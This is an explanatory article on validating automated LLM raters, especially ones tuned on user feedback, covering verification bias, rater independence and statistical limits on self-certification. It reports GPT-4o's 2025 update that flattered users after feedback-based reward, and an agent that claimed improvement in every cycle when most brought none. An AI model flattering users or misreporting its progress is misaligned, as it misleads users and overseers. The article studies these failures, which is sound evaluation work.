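# Validating automated raters that learn from user feedback

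## What an automated rater is and what it would mean to certify one

An automated rater is a model that scores the outputs of other AI systems. Developers and researchers use raters to estimate how often a chatbot's answers are correct, how well it writes, or whether its replies on political questions favor one side. The rater is usually a large language model (LLM), like the chatbots it scores, and researchers also call it an LLM judge, an autorater or a grader. A verdict is the score or label a rater gives one output, and the evaluated system is the AI system that produced that output. Many raters are general-purpose models that work from a written prompt, but a developer can also tune a rater on users' reactions to its earlier verdicts.

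### What goes in and what comes out

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats a rater as a function. Its inputs are the item to score, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one item by itself, two side by side, or a whole list to rank) and, where one exists, a reference answer. It returns a result, an explanation of the result and suggestions for improving the item. The type of evaluation matters because different types can give contradictory results. A rater that gives one answer a 5 and another a 4 may still pick the lower-scored answer when both appear in the same prompt.

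*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes the prompt for a rater of political slant. The rater receives a user's request, the chatbot's reply, written instructions and two "anchor" replies, one calibrated to be left-wing and the other right-wing. It returns a bias score from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), with 3 for balanced, and a helpfulness score from 0 to 2. The researchers use these scores in training, so the helpfulness score is needed to keep the chatbot from doing well just by giving noncommittal replies that rate a 3 for bias. A 3 means only that the reply falls midway between the two anchors, so whoever writes the anchors also decides where the middle is.

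### How raters took over much of the scoring

Older scoring programs such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference answer. That works poorly for travel blog posts or advice, which have no single right wording. People can score such texts, but doing so is slow and expensive.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the alternative "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic study of it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and collected answers from six models. They then compared the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people in 85% of cases, while the people agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66%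 and 63%.

The models in that study are several generations old and its numbers are out of date, but people still rely on its argument that a rater can stand in for people if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. There were reasons for caution from the start. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, and in at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately. Adding a previously worked-out solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3. More recently, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that predictors that use only the surface form of the answers reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so part of the agreement between GPT-4 and the students may have little to do with quality.

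Adoption was still quick. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. (They used LLMs to read the papers, and checked the LLMs against human readers on a sample of 110.) Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM rater before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share reporting human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Papers that used a rater were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation too, so raters did not quite replace it. But only 254 of the 679 papers that used a rater checked its verdicts against human judgments.

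*Poli-Bias* (2026), a current and fairly careful example, measures whether chatbots treat countries differently in international political conflicts. Its rater, a Claude model from Anthropic, compares two replies to a scenario, one for each of two countries, and scores the pair from 0 to 3 on five dimensions of bias. It must support each score with quotations from both replies and name the country that any inconsistency favours. The researchers tested no Anthropic chatbots, so the rater never scored its own model family. They also rescored every pair with a model from another family, GLM-4.7, and had two people score 50 pairs without seeing the verdicts. The two models ranked the chatbots in a consistent order, and the researchers describe the main rater's agreement with the two people as reasonable.

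### Consistent, accurate, neutral

Raters do not always agree so well. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a panel of LLM raters to look for political bias in articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Every rater found more bias in Grokipedia, but some were substantially stricter than others, so the number of articles judged biased depends on the rater. Anyone who wants to know that number has to choose which rater to believe, and would want some assurance about the choice.

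That assurance could concern the rater's consistency, accuracy or neutrality. A consistent rater gives the same verdict when it sees an item again, even with a change that should make no difference, such as the order of two answers. An accurate rater's verdicts match the truth about the items, although human judgments usually have to stand in for that truth. A neutral rater's error rates do not depend on which system, developer or viewpoint an output comes from. A neutral rater will still flag one chatbot more often than another if that chatbot really is more slanted.

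Describing a rater's accuracy takes at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the rater marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative. In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 chatbot replies on political questions are truly slanted. The rater flags 180 of these and 70 of the other 700, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%.

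| | Truly slanted | Not slanted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater flags | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Rater does not flag | 120 | 630 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity: 180 / 300 = 0.60
- Specificity: 630 / 700 = 0.90
- Flagged share: 250 / 1,000 = 25%
- Agreement with the truth: (180 + 630) / 1,000 = 81%

The rater in the table flags less than the true 30% of replies because its 120 misses outnumber its 70 false alarms. Its accuracy is 81%, but a rater that never flags anything would reach 70% on the same replies. It misses two in every five slanted replies.

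Real raters can be just as lopsided. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM rater graded a chatbot's answers to questions about statute law and agreed with human annotators on 88.3% of them. It accepted 85% of the answers the annotators accepted (61.2 of 72.0 percentage points) and rejected 97% of those they rejected (27.1 of 28.0). The overall agreement rate doesn't show that nearly all the disagreement came from the rater being stricter, for instance by failing answers that were right but underspecified.

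A rater can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM raters in March and April 2026. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased rater. On JudgeBench, a test whose labels record objective correctness, it matched 64.5% of the labels, and guessing would match about half. The high repeatability is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers ran every rater at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output and so makes a position preference repeat from run to run.

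Chen and colleagues compare a rater that is merely consistent to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly repeatable but doesn't measure temperature. They gave seven raters edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, and others made the claim overreach its evidence. At a setting where verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the wording edits, they changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) accordingly measures a rater's stability under reworded prompts separately from its agreement with human assessments.

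Consistent raters are not necessarily neutral either. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three raters from different developers, which agreed closely on the political values in chatbots' replies. The raters also scored three control replies on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The left-leaning control averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5, with the raters barely differing on the last. This suggests that the raters all lean left, but the balanced reply may itself have leaned slightly left, and it is impossible to tell which from a single reply.

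*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) provides better evidence because its experiment held the text fixed. Four LLMs rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements on contested topics. With no author named, average ratings stayed above 90% for every combination of rater and source. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models gave lower ratings. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6% overall and about 24% on international politics. Models newer than these early-2025 ones may behave differently, but the experiment shows that near-unanimous raters can all be influenced by who supposedly wrote the text.

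*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes an automatic scorer that was accurate but not neutral. It labelled whether chatbots made unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Over 288 replies, it agreed with the reference labels 92.4% of the time, but its false-positive rate (one minus specificity) ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the user's prompt was phrased. Anyone using it to compare two phrasings would therefore mistake part of the scorer's error for a difference in the chatbots' behaviour. In a separate audit of 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed a gap of 9.3 points between two phrasings, while the reference labels showed a gap of 2.3.

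The lowest and highest rates come from small counts (1 of 38 replies and 7 of 21), and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates. The reference labels also came from another LLM, with no human involved. The groups here are phrasings of a prompt, while political neutrality concerns developers and viewpoints. But the same arithmetic would apply if the groups were left-leaning and right-leaning replies, so a rater with 92% agreement could still wrongly flag one side far more often than the other.

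Neutrality alone is worth little. A rater that flags replies by tossing a coin has the same error rates for everybody.

### Independent of what?

The value of a certificate, whichever property it covers, depends on the data, models and people used in the test. Validation is independent when all of these are separate from the rater, its tuning and the systems the rater evaluates. A test can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

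Test data are independent when the labels played no part in building the rater and no model being tested produced them. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, because using a model would have meant testing models against themselves. Rescoring the same data with a different rater does not make the data independent. Crayton had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, rescore the same 288 replies, and it matched the reference labels in 94.8% of cases. Crayton counts this only as corroboration, because the second model used the same replies and framing, was compared with the same reference labels, and was also one of the evaluated systems.

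Independence of model means that the rater, the system it evaluates and any model that helps with the checking do not share a lineage. A rater may favour text from its own family. It may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the text, and so give high marks to errors that neither can detect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a GPT-based rater scoring clinical text that a GPT model wrote. Chen and colleagues guarded against these shared gaps by using three unrelated model families to write, verify and judge the edits.

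The closest precedent for institutional independence is "independent verification and validation" (IV&V) in software engineering, in which a team separate from the developers examines the product. A National Academies Press volume defines independence as the team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. NASA distinguishes technical, managerial and cost independence. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, from the Malaysian government's digital department, Jabatan Digital Negara, cites the engineering standard IEEE 1012-2012 for a nearly identical list (managerial, technical, financial) and adds that the independence must be perceived as well as real. For a rater, this would mean that someone other than its builder chooses the test cases, controls the budget and can report a bad result.

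*Poli-Bias* had a rater from outside the tested families and human scorers who worked blind, but the team that designed the rater also organised the checks on it, which is ordinary practice in research. Conversely, an outside auditor with its own staff and money could be independent of the developer but still lack independent data, if it tested the rater on the same user reactions that the developer had used to tune it.

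A developer who tunes a rater in this way can readily cite those reactions as evidence that it works. Can a rater that learns from them certify its own accuracy and neutrality? What must a check contain to be independent of both the rater and the systems the rater scores?

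## How user feedback changes the rater

### One turn of the loop

*Align LLM judges with human feedback*, from the data and AI software company Databricks, describes how customers can tune a rater on human feedback. The process starts with traces, which are records of single runs of an application. In the example, a chatbot writes a product description, and a rater grades it excellent, good, fair or poor and gives a reason. The software saves the grade with the trace. Subject experts then open the trace, see the rater's grade and enter their own. A function called align() takes the traces that have both grades and returns a new rater, which the developer can use on live traffic. Reviewers can then grade the same outputs as the new rater to repeat the process.

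Databricks says that 10 traces are enough to start, though 50 to 100 work better, and that this tuning improves agreement with human assessments by 30 to 50 percent. The vendor's documentation cites no experiment for that improvement and doesn't specify whether "percent" means percentage points. For a rater that agrees with people 60% of the time, a 30 percent improvement could mean 78% or 90% agreement.

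The documentation also includes a function for checking that the tuning worked, which counts how often the old and new raters match the human grade on a set of test traces. But it never tells the developer to keep those traces out of the tuning, so the test data may not be independent. (The function also divides by the number of all test traces, including any that nobody graded, so missing grades make both raters look worse than they are.)

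Developers can turn the grades into a new rater in several ways. Databricks' template for a custom optimiser collects the feedback, analyses where the rater and the humans disagreed, and writes better instructions for the same underlying model. A developer can also store corrected verdicts and put them in the prompt as examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make the corrected verdicts more likely. With enough data, a developer can train or retrain a reward model, which turns a chatbot's reply into a score, and use the scores to train the chatbot. Anyone can read new instructions or stored examples to see what the rater picked up from its users, but changed weights are much harder to inspect.

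Someone first has to decide which reactions count and what they mean. Databricks asks for at least 30% negative examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as LLM raters, and keeps the candidate that best matches a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. EvalGen makes the stronger assumption that a thumbs-up is a pass on every criterion. If a user likes a reply despite one broken rule, EvalGen therefore marks down the candidate that detected the broken rule.

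A rater built from a few user grades can still make many mistakes. Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 grades for each of two tasks and compared the checks it produced with their own grades of all the outputs. On product descriptions, the checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, they caught 33% of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones.

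### Who reacts

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen on the task of extracting names from tweets. After grading some outputs, the practitioners looked at a table of the checks' verdicts on all 100. One went through it row by row, while the other eight mostly looked at the outputs that a check had failed. This finds false alarms quickly, but it will almost never turn up a bad output that the check passed.

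Users of a public product plausibly do something similar, because a flag gives them something to object to. In the running example, the rater flags 250 of 1,000 chatbot replies. Suppose users react to 50% of the flagged replies and 10% of the others, and everyone who reacts judges correctly whether the reply is slanted.

| Replies with a reaction | Truly slanted | Not slanted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
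| Rater flags | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Rater does not flag | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

- Sensitivity in the feedback: 90 / 102 = 0.88 (true value 0.60)
- Specificity in the feedback: 63 / 98 = 0.64 (true value 0.90)

The rater's real weakness is that it misses slanted replies, but a developer who trusted this table would think it catches nearly all of them and flags far too many replies that aren't slanted. The overall agreement rate does little to reveal this mistake, since it is 76.5% in the feedback and the true rate is 81%.

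The error also affects tuning. Suppose the developer has two candidate versions of the rater. The first clears 20 of the 70 false alarms, the second catches 60 of the 120 misses, and neither changes anything else. On the stored feedback, the first fixes about 10 disagreements (half of 20) and the second fixes about 6 (a tenth of 60). The developer would pick the first, although the second fixes three times as many errors and would raise sensitivity from 60% to 80%.

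### What weighting can repair

Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades under the name of verification bias. A reference test such as a biopsy is costly or invasive, so doctors tend to order it for patients whose screening test came back positive. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. In the terms of the running example, it rewrites sensitivity as:

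Sensitivity = P(slanted | flagged) × P(flagged) / [P(slanted | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(slanted | not flagged) × P(not flagged)]

The developer can estimate each of these quantities without bias. The shares of flagged and unflagged replies (0.25 and 0.75) come from the rater's logs, which cover all 1,000 replies. The rest come from the user reactions. Of the 125 flagged replies with a reaction, 90 (72%) are slanted, as are 12 (16%) of the 75 unflagged replies with a reaction. These percentages match the true shares because, within each group, users in this example react to the same fraction of replies whether or not the rater was right.

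- Corrected sensitivity: (0.72 × 0.25) / (0.72 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.75) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60
- Corrected specificity: (0.84 × 0.75) / (0.84 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.25) = 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90

Weighting each reaction by the inverse of the response rate gives the same result. Half of the flagged replies got a reaction, so each of those reactions counts twice. One in ten unflagged replies got a reaction, so each of those counts ten times. This restores the original table of 180, 70, 120 and 630.

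The correction can be large with real data. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency-room patients with chest pain, all of whom had a stress echocardiogram. Doctors then checked for coronary artery disease in 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the patients they checked, the echocardiogram had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 65.0%. After correction, sensitivity fell to 24.0% and specificity rose to 94.4%.

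Heavy weights also magnify the effect of chance. The corrected sensitivity in the running example depends on 12 reports of slanted replies that the rater missed, each counted ten times. If 8 of the same 75 reactions had been reports of a miss, the estimate would be 0.69, and with 16 it would be 0.53. If the product only lets users respond to flags, there are no reports of misses to weight, and the rater's sensitivity cannot be estimated from the feedback.

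A more basic limit is the assumption that, among replies with the same verdict, users are equally likely to react whether the verdict is right or wrong. Developers can relax this assumption a little by computing separate response rates for anything else they record, such as the topic of the question. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* makes a similar adjustment for patients whose chance of a reference test depends on several screening results. But this kind of weighting doesn't help if users react because they can see that the verdict is wrong. The next table changes only which unflagged replies prompt the 75 reactions.

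| Unflagged replies that users react to | Slanted / not slanted | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of all of them | 12 / 63 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 25% of slanted, 7% of the rest | 30 / 45 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 5% of slanted, 11% of the rest | 6 / 69 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The response rates in the developer's logs would be the same in all three cases, so the weights would be too. It isn't obvious which way real users err. Someone annoyed by a slanted reply has reason to complain that the rater missed the slant, while someone who shares the slant may not notice it, which is a particular worry when most users lean the same way.

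If developers knew how much more likely users were to react to a slanted reply than to an unslanted one with the same verdict, they could correct for that as well. This ratio is rarely known, as Alonzo points out about its medical equivalent. He also describes a method that calculates every result the unchecked cases could produce, without making assumptions about them. In the running example, where 800 replies have no reaction, this method would give a sensitivity anywhere between 12% and 95%. To narrow the range, the developer would have to label a random sample of the ignored replies, and those labels would not be user feedback.

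### What the reactions measure

The calculations so far assume that users who react are right. Weighting can't fix wrong labels, and there are several reasons to expect some.

In Databricks' workflow, reviewers can see the rater's grade before they enter their own. Shankar and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to rely too much on AI systems. They also mention a preprint in which MIT researchers claimed that GPT-4 could ace the university's exam in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked it within hours, partly because the researchers had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers.

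Suppose that users in the running example accept a wrong verdict half the time. After weighting, the developer would count 215 slanted replies among the 250 flagged ones (180 plus half of the 70 false alarms) and 60 among the 750 unflagged ones (half of the 120 misses). Sensitivity would appear to be 215/275, or 0.78, and specificity 690/725, or 0.95. Selective reactions pushed one figure up and the other down, but accepting wrong verdicts raises both, so the more users trust the rater, the more accurate it appears. The 50% rate is hypothetical, but a developer could measure the real one by hiding the verdict from a random half of the reviewers.

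Users' opinions of a chatbot also depend on what they are told about it beforehand. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six chatbots, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first saw a page introducing the chatbot, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw the page for the chatbot they were about to use, another third saw one for a stronger model, and the rest saw one for a weaker model. Everyone then used their chatbot to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

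Before the tasks, people who had seen the stronger model's page rated the chatbot's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who had seen the weaker model's page rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which chatbot people had actually used, and the page they had seen had no significant effect. Changes in people's opinion of the chatbot were predicted by whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, but not by how well they did on the tasks.

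The title is slightly overstated, since opinions did move towards the chatbots' real abilities. The finding about task performance is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-5's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.30, about the same as the humans' scores with each other. For work done with the GPT models, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Such a noisy measure of performance is unlikely to predict anything. The lasting effect of the introduction seems more solid, at least over a single session, because it doesn't depend on those scores.

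Morabito and colleagues studied people's ratings of chatbots, and people might respond differently when rating a rater's verdicts. But a developer might announce a new version in the terms Databricks uses for its tuning, which it describes as a way to turn generic raters into "domain-specific experts". If users then agree with the new version more often, some of the increase may come from the announcement. Showing users the same verdicts under the old and new names would separate the announcement's effect from the effect of any change in the verdicts.

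Even careful reviewers may not have fixed standards. Shankar and colleagues found that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but worked out their criteria by grading. They call this criteria drift, meaning a change in the people rather than a change over time in how the rater scores. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count.

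A set of stored grades can therefore mix several standards, and a rater tuned on all of them will learn a blend that no reviewer ever held. One participant added to the problem by twice giving a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

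The study was small, with nine people working for up to 40 minutes, and standards might settle with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce new kinds of output. The later standard may well be better, since it comes from someone who has seen more of what can go wrong. But then the earlier grades need redoing, and a workflow that only accumulates feedback never redoes them.

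### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the episode. Users were reacting to the chatbot's replies and did not see a rater's verdicts. But their reactions were used in a reward signal, which serves as a rater during training by scoring replies, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

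ChatGPT's users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update added a reward signal based on this data. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the company's early assessment is that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so its account doesn't establish how much of the damage came from the feedback signal.

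Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the ones the company used to approve the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, using measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and they seemed to like it. This test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because if people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will get more approval than it did before. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' reactions and launched the update.

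The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend. Feedback from the whole user population, including people who write in to complain, can reveal things that a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a small trial does not.

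### Raters tuned without users

Given these problems, a developer might prefer to leave users out and let the rater learn from its own verdicts. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, is a well-known early attempt. It started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model now several generations old, and used no human judgments of which answers were better.

Wang and colleagues constructed pairs of answers for which they already knew the likely winner. For each of about 20,000 questions from real users, the model Mixtral wrote an answer. It then altered the question slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version. This second answer should be a poor answer to the original question. The rater compared each pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept one comparison in which the rater chose the intended winner, and discarded the pair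 if there was none. They fine-tuned the original model on these comparisons, used the improved rater to produce a new batch, and repeated this for five rounds.

The rater's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of answer pairs with a known better answer, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Tuning the same model on 10,000 human annotations gave 85.6%. The RewardBench result is fairly good evidence that the method worked, because the test came from outside the training loop. The rater's accuracy on its own training data would have been useless as evidence, since Wang and colleagues had removed every comparison it got "wrong".

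But the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. On MT-Bench, which uses human votes as labels, agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, with a dip to 77.5% in between. On HelpSteer2, which also records human preferences, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The rater may have become much better at detecting when an answer doesn't fit the question, which is what the constructed pairs teach, without getting much closer to people's preferences in general. The filter also dropped a pair from a round if the rater chose the wrong answer all 15 times, so the rater never trained on its most consistent mistakes.

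This rater learned from more than its own verdicts. The pairs were built so that the right answers were known, and only verdicts that matched those answers were kept for training. Without that check, fine-tuning a rater on its own verdicts would just make it more likely to repeat them.

Constructed data can also make a rater worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared ways of prompting a rater to score long answers. The simplest method gave the rater one prompt containing the scoring rubric. A more elaborate method used DSPy, a program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the version that scores best on a validation set. For this synthetic validation set, GPT-4.1 wrote answers intended to earn particular scores, with some real graded answers as a guide.

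The researchers then tested both methods with five models on four sets of answers that human experts had graded. DSPy's prompt had a larger average error than the plain rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations. Some of the differences were negligible, but others were large. When GPT-4o graded school essays, its average error was 12% of the scoring scale with the plain rubric and 33% with the optimised prompt. For GPT-4.1 on a test of harmful chatbot replies, the corresponding errors were 10% and 47%.

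Dev and colleagues suggest that DSPy overfitted the synthetic data, finding prompts that suited those examples but did not carry over to real answers. This is plausible but may not be the full explanation. On one of the four sets, a biology task, four different models had exactly the same error of 0.188 under DSPy, whereas their errors with the plain rubric ranged from 0.038 to 0.060. Ordinary overfitting seems unlikely to produce identical errors, so the optimised prompts may have broken the grading in some cruder way.

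The researchers kept a synthetic answer only if a second model, o4-mini, gave it the score that GPT-4.1 was aiming for. An expert then reviewed the remaining answers and corrected any grades that seemed wrong. The prompts tuned on this data still did badly when the researchers compared the resulting scores with the experts' grades of real answers.

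## Why a rater's own data cannot certify it

Dev and colleagues could tell that their optimised prompts were bad because they had experts' grades of real answers to compare them with. A developer without such grades might hope to use the rater's own records instead, meaning its verdicts, its stated confidence and users' reactions to it. The argument that this can't work has three premises:

1. Certifying a rater's accuracy means stating its sensitivity and specificity within known margins. Certifying its neutrality means doing so separately for each developer or viewpoint and showing that the rates match.
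2. Both rates compare verdicts with the truth, so anyone who estimates them needs the truth about some items, or an assumption that takes its place.
3. The rater's verdicts do not supply the truth about the items, and neither does feedback that depends on those verdicts.

It follows that the rater's own data cannot certify it unless some outside assumption fills the gap.

The same stored reactions can fit very different sensitivities, depending on who reacts and how readily people accept a wrong verdict. The developer can't learn either of these from the reactions alone. This supports Premise 3, even though users sometimes know the truth and a correction from such a user is evidence.

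### Three explanations of one flagged share

Suppose a rater flags 250 of 1,000 chatbot replies as slanted, and the developer knows nothing else. At least three explanations fit.

| | Truly slanted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect rater | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater from the running example | 30% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 180 | 70 | 120 |
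| Rater with many false alarms | 10% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 70 | 180 | 30 |

All three follow from the same equation:

Flagged share = slanted share × sensitivity + (1 − slanted share) × (1 − specificity)

- Perfect rater: 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 0.00 = 0.25
- Running example: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25
- Many false alarms: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.25

The developer has one equation and three unknowns. Depending on the explanation, a flag is right 100%, 72% or 28% of the time. A million more verdicts would make the 25% estimate more precise but would not help the developer choose between the explanations.

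The same gap affects neutrality. A rater that flags 25% of the replies from each of two chatbots may look even-handed even if the first is slanted 30% of the time and the second 10%. This can happen when the rater misses much of the slant in the first and wrongly flags replies from the second.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this result for any number of models and repeated prompts. Suppose the raters respond to slanted and unslanted replies in the same way. Their verdicts would then look the same whatever share of the replies was slanted, so the verdicts alone can't rule out any share from 0% to 100%. Assuming that raters flag slanted replies at least as often as others doesn't help, because equal rates satisfy that assumption too. Collecting more data doesn't help either. Any method that always gives an interval,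 and whose interval contains the true share 95% of the time whatever the raters' errors, must return the interval from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

Even if everyone agrees that a modern rater does better than flagging replies at random, the developer needs to know how much better, and outside labels can show this. Suppose labels establish that sensitivity is at least 0.60 and specificity at least 0.90. If the rater flags 25% of replies, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's bounds imply that between 17% and 42% of all replies are slanted.

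### What the rater's records do show

Some of the usual evidence is informative about something, even though none of it gives sensitivity or specificity.

Running a rater twice can reveal errors, because if it gives the same reply two different verdicts, one of them is wrong. A rater that changes its verdict on 20% of replies must therefore be wrong in at least 10% of its verdicts across both runs. But consistency doesn't show that a rater is accurate, since each of the three raters in the table could give the same verdicts on every run.

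A majority vote over many repeats doesn't solve this problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the majority will be right only if the model is right more than half the time about both kinds of item. The smallest model in that study accepted about 88% of the answers that matched a reference answer and 79% of those that didn't. If its errors vary at random from one repeat to the next, a vote over enough repeats would accept almost every wrong answer.

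A rater's stated confidence comes from the same model as its verdicts. If it is well calibrated, 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right, but checking this requires knowing which verdicts are right. Confidence may still help a developer decide which items to have people label first.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment on a related kind of self-report. An AI agent made changes over repeated cycles, and Park and Choi measured the effect of each change with a simulator of users that the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. The study is a small pilot in a preliminary draft, but a claim that the agent makes every time can't help anyone tell which changes worked.

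A rater's agreement with user feedback can rise even if the rater hasn't changed, when users come to trust it more and accept more of its mistakes. A product team may still want closer agreement.

Comparing a rater with other models can expose a rater with unusual views, but not a bias that all the models share. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses one model, Qwen3.5-397B, to judge whether chatbots take sides in conversations. To check it, the researchers had four models, including Qwen, judge the same 300 conversations. Pairs of judges disagreed on 10–22% of them, which the researchers attributed to ambiguous conversations rather than to a bias in any one judge. That may be right, but all four judges could still share a bias.

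Raters can also agree closely for reasons other than the quality of the answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three frontier models score the answers of 32 LLMs. The three raters ranked the LLMs almost identically (rank correlation of 0.99) but agreed much less about individual answers (average correlation of 0.72). Giving the raters the same rubric structure alone restored 62% of their total agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that raters often write sophisticated critiques while basing their scores on shared surface features.

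Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that this sort of checking is inherently circular. They say a claim gains support only from new observations or from externally validated rules of inference. A second language model that calls the first one's output correct provides neither, and they say a better second model wouldn't change this.

A second model could be good evidence about a reply if someone has measured its error rates, just as a thermometer can be good evidence of temperature once it has been tested against known temperatures. Treating any model's output as weak evidence regardless of its record therefore goes too far. The circularity arises when nobody has measured the second model's error rates.

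### Estimating accuracy without the truth

The best reply to this argument comes from statistics, where methods for estimating error rates without an answer key are more than forty years old. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of individual observers who fill in patient records, even when nobody knows the true answers. The method starts with a guess about the true answers, uses it to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this a latent-class method because the true class of each item is latent, or hidden.

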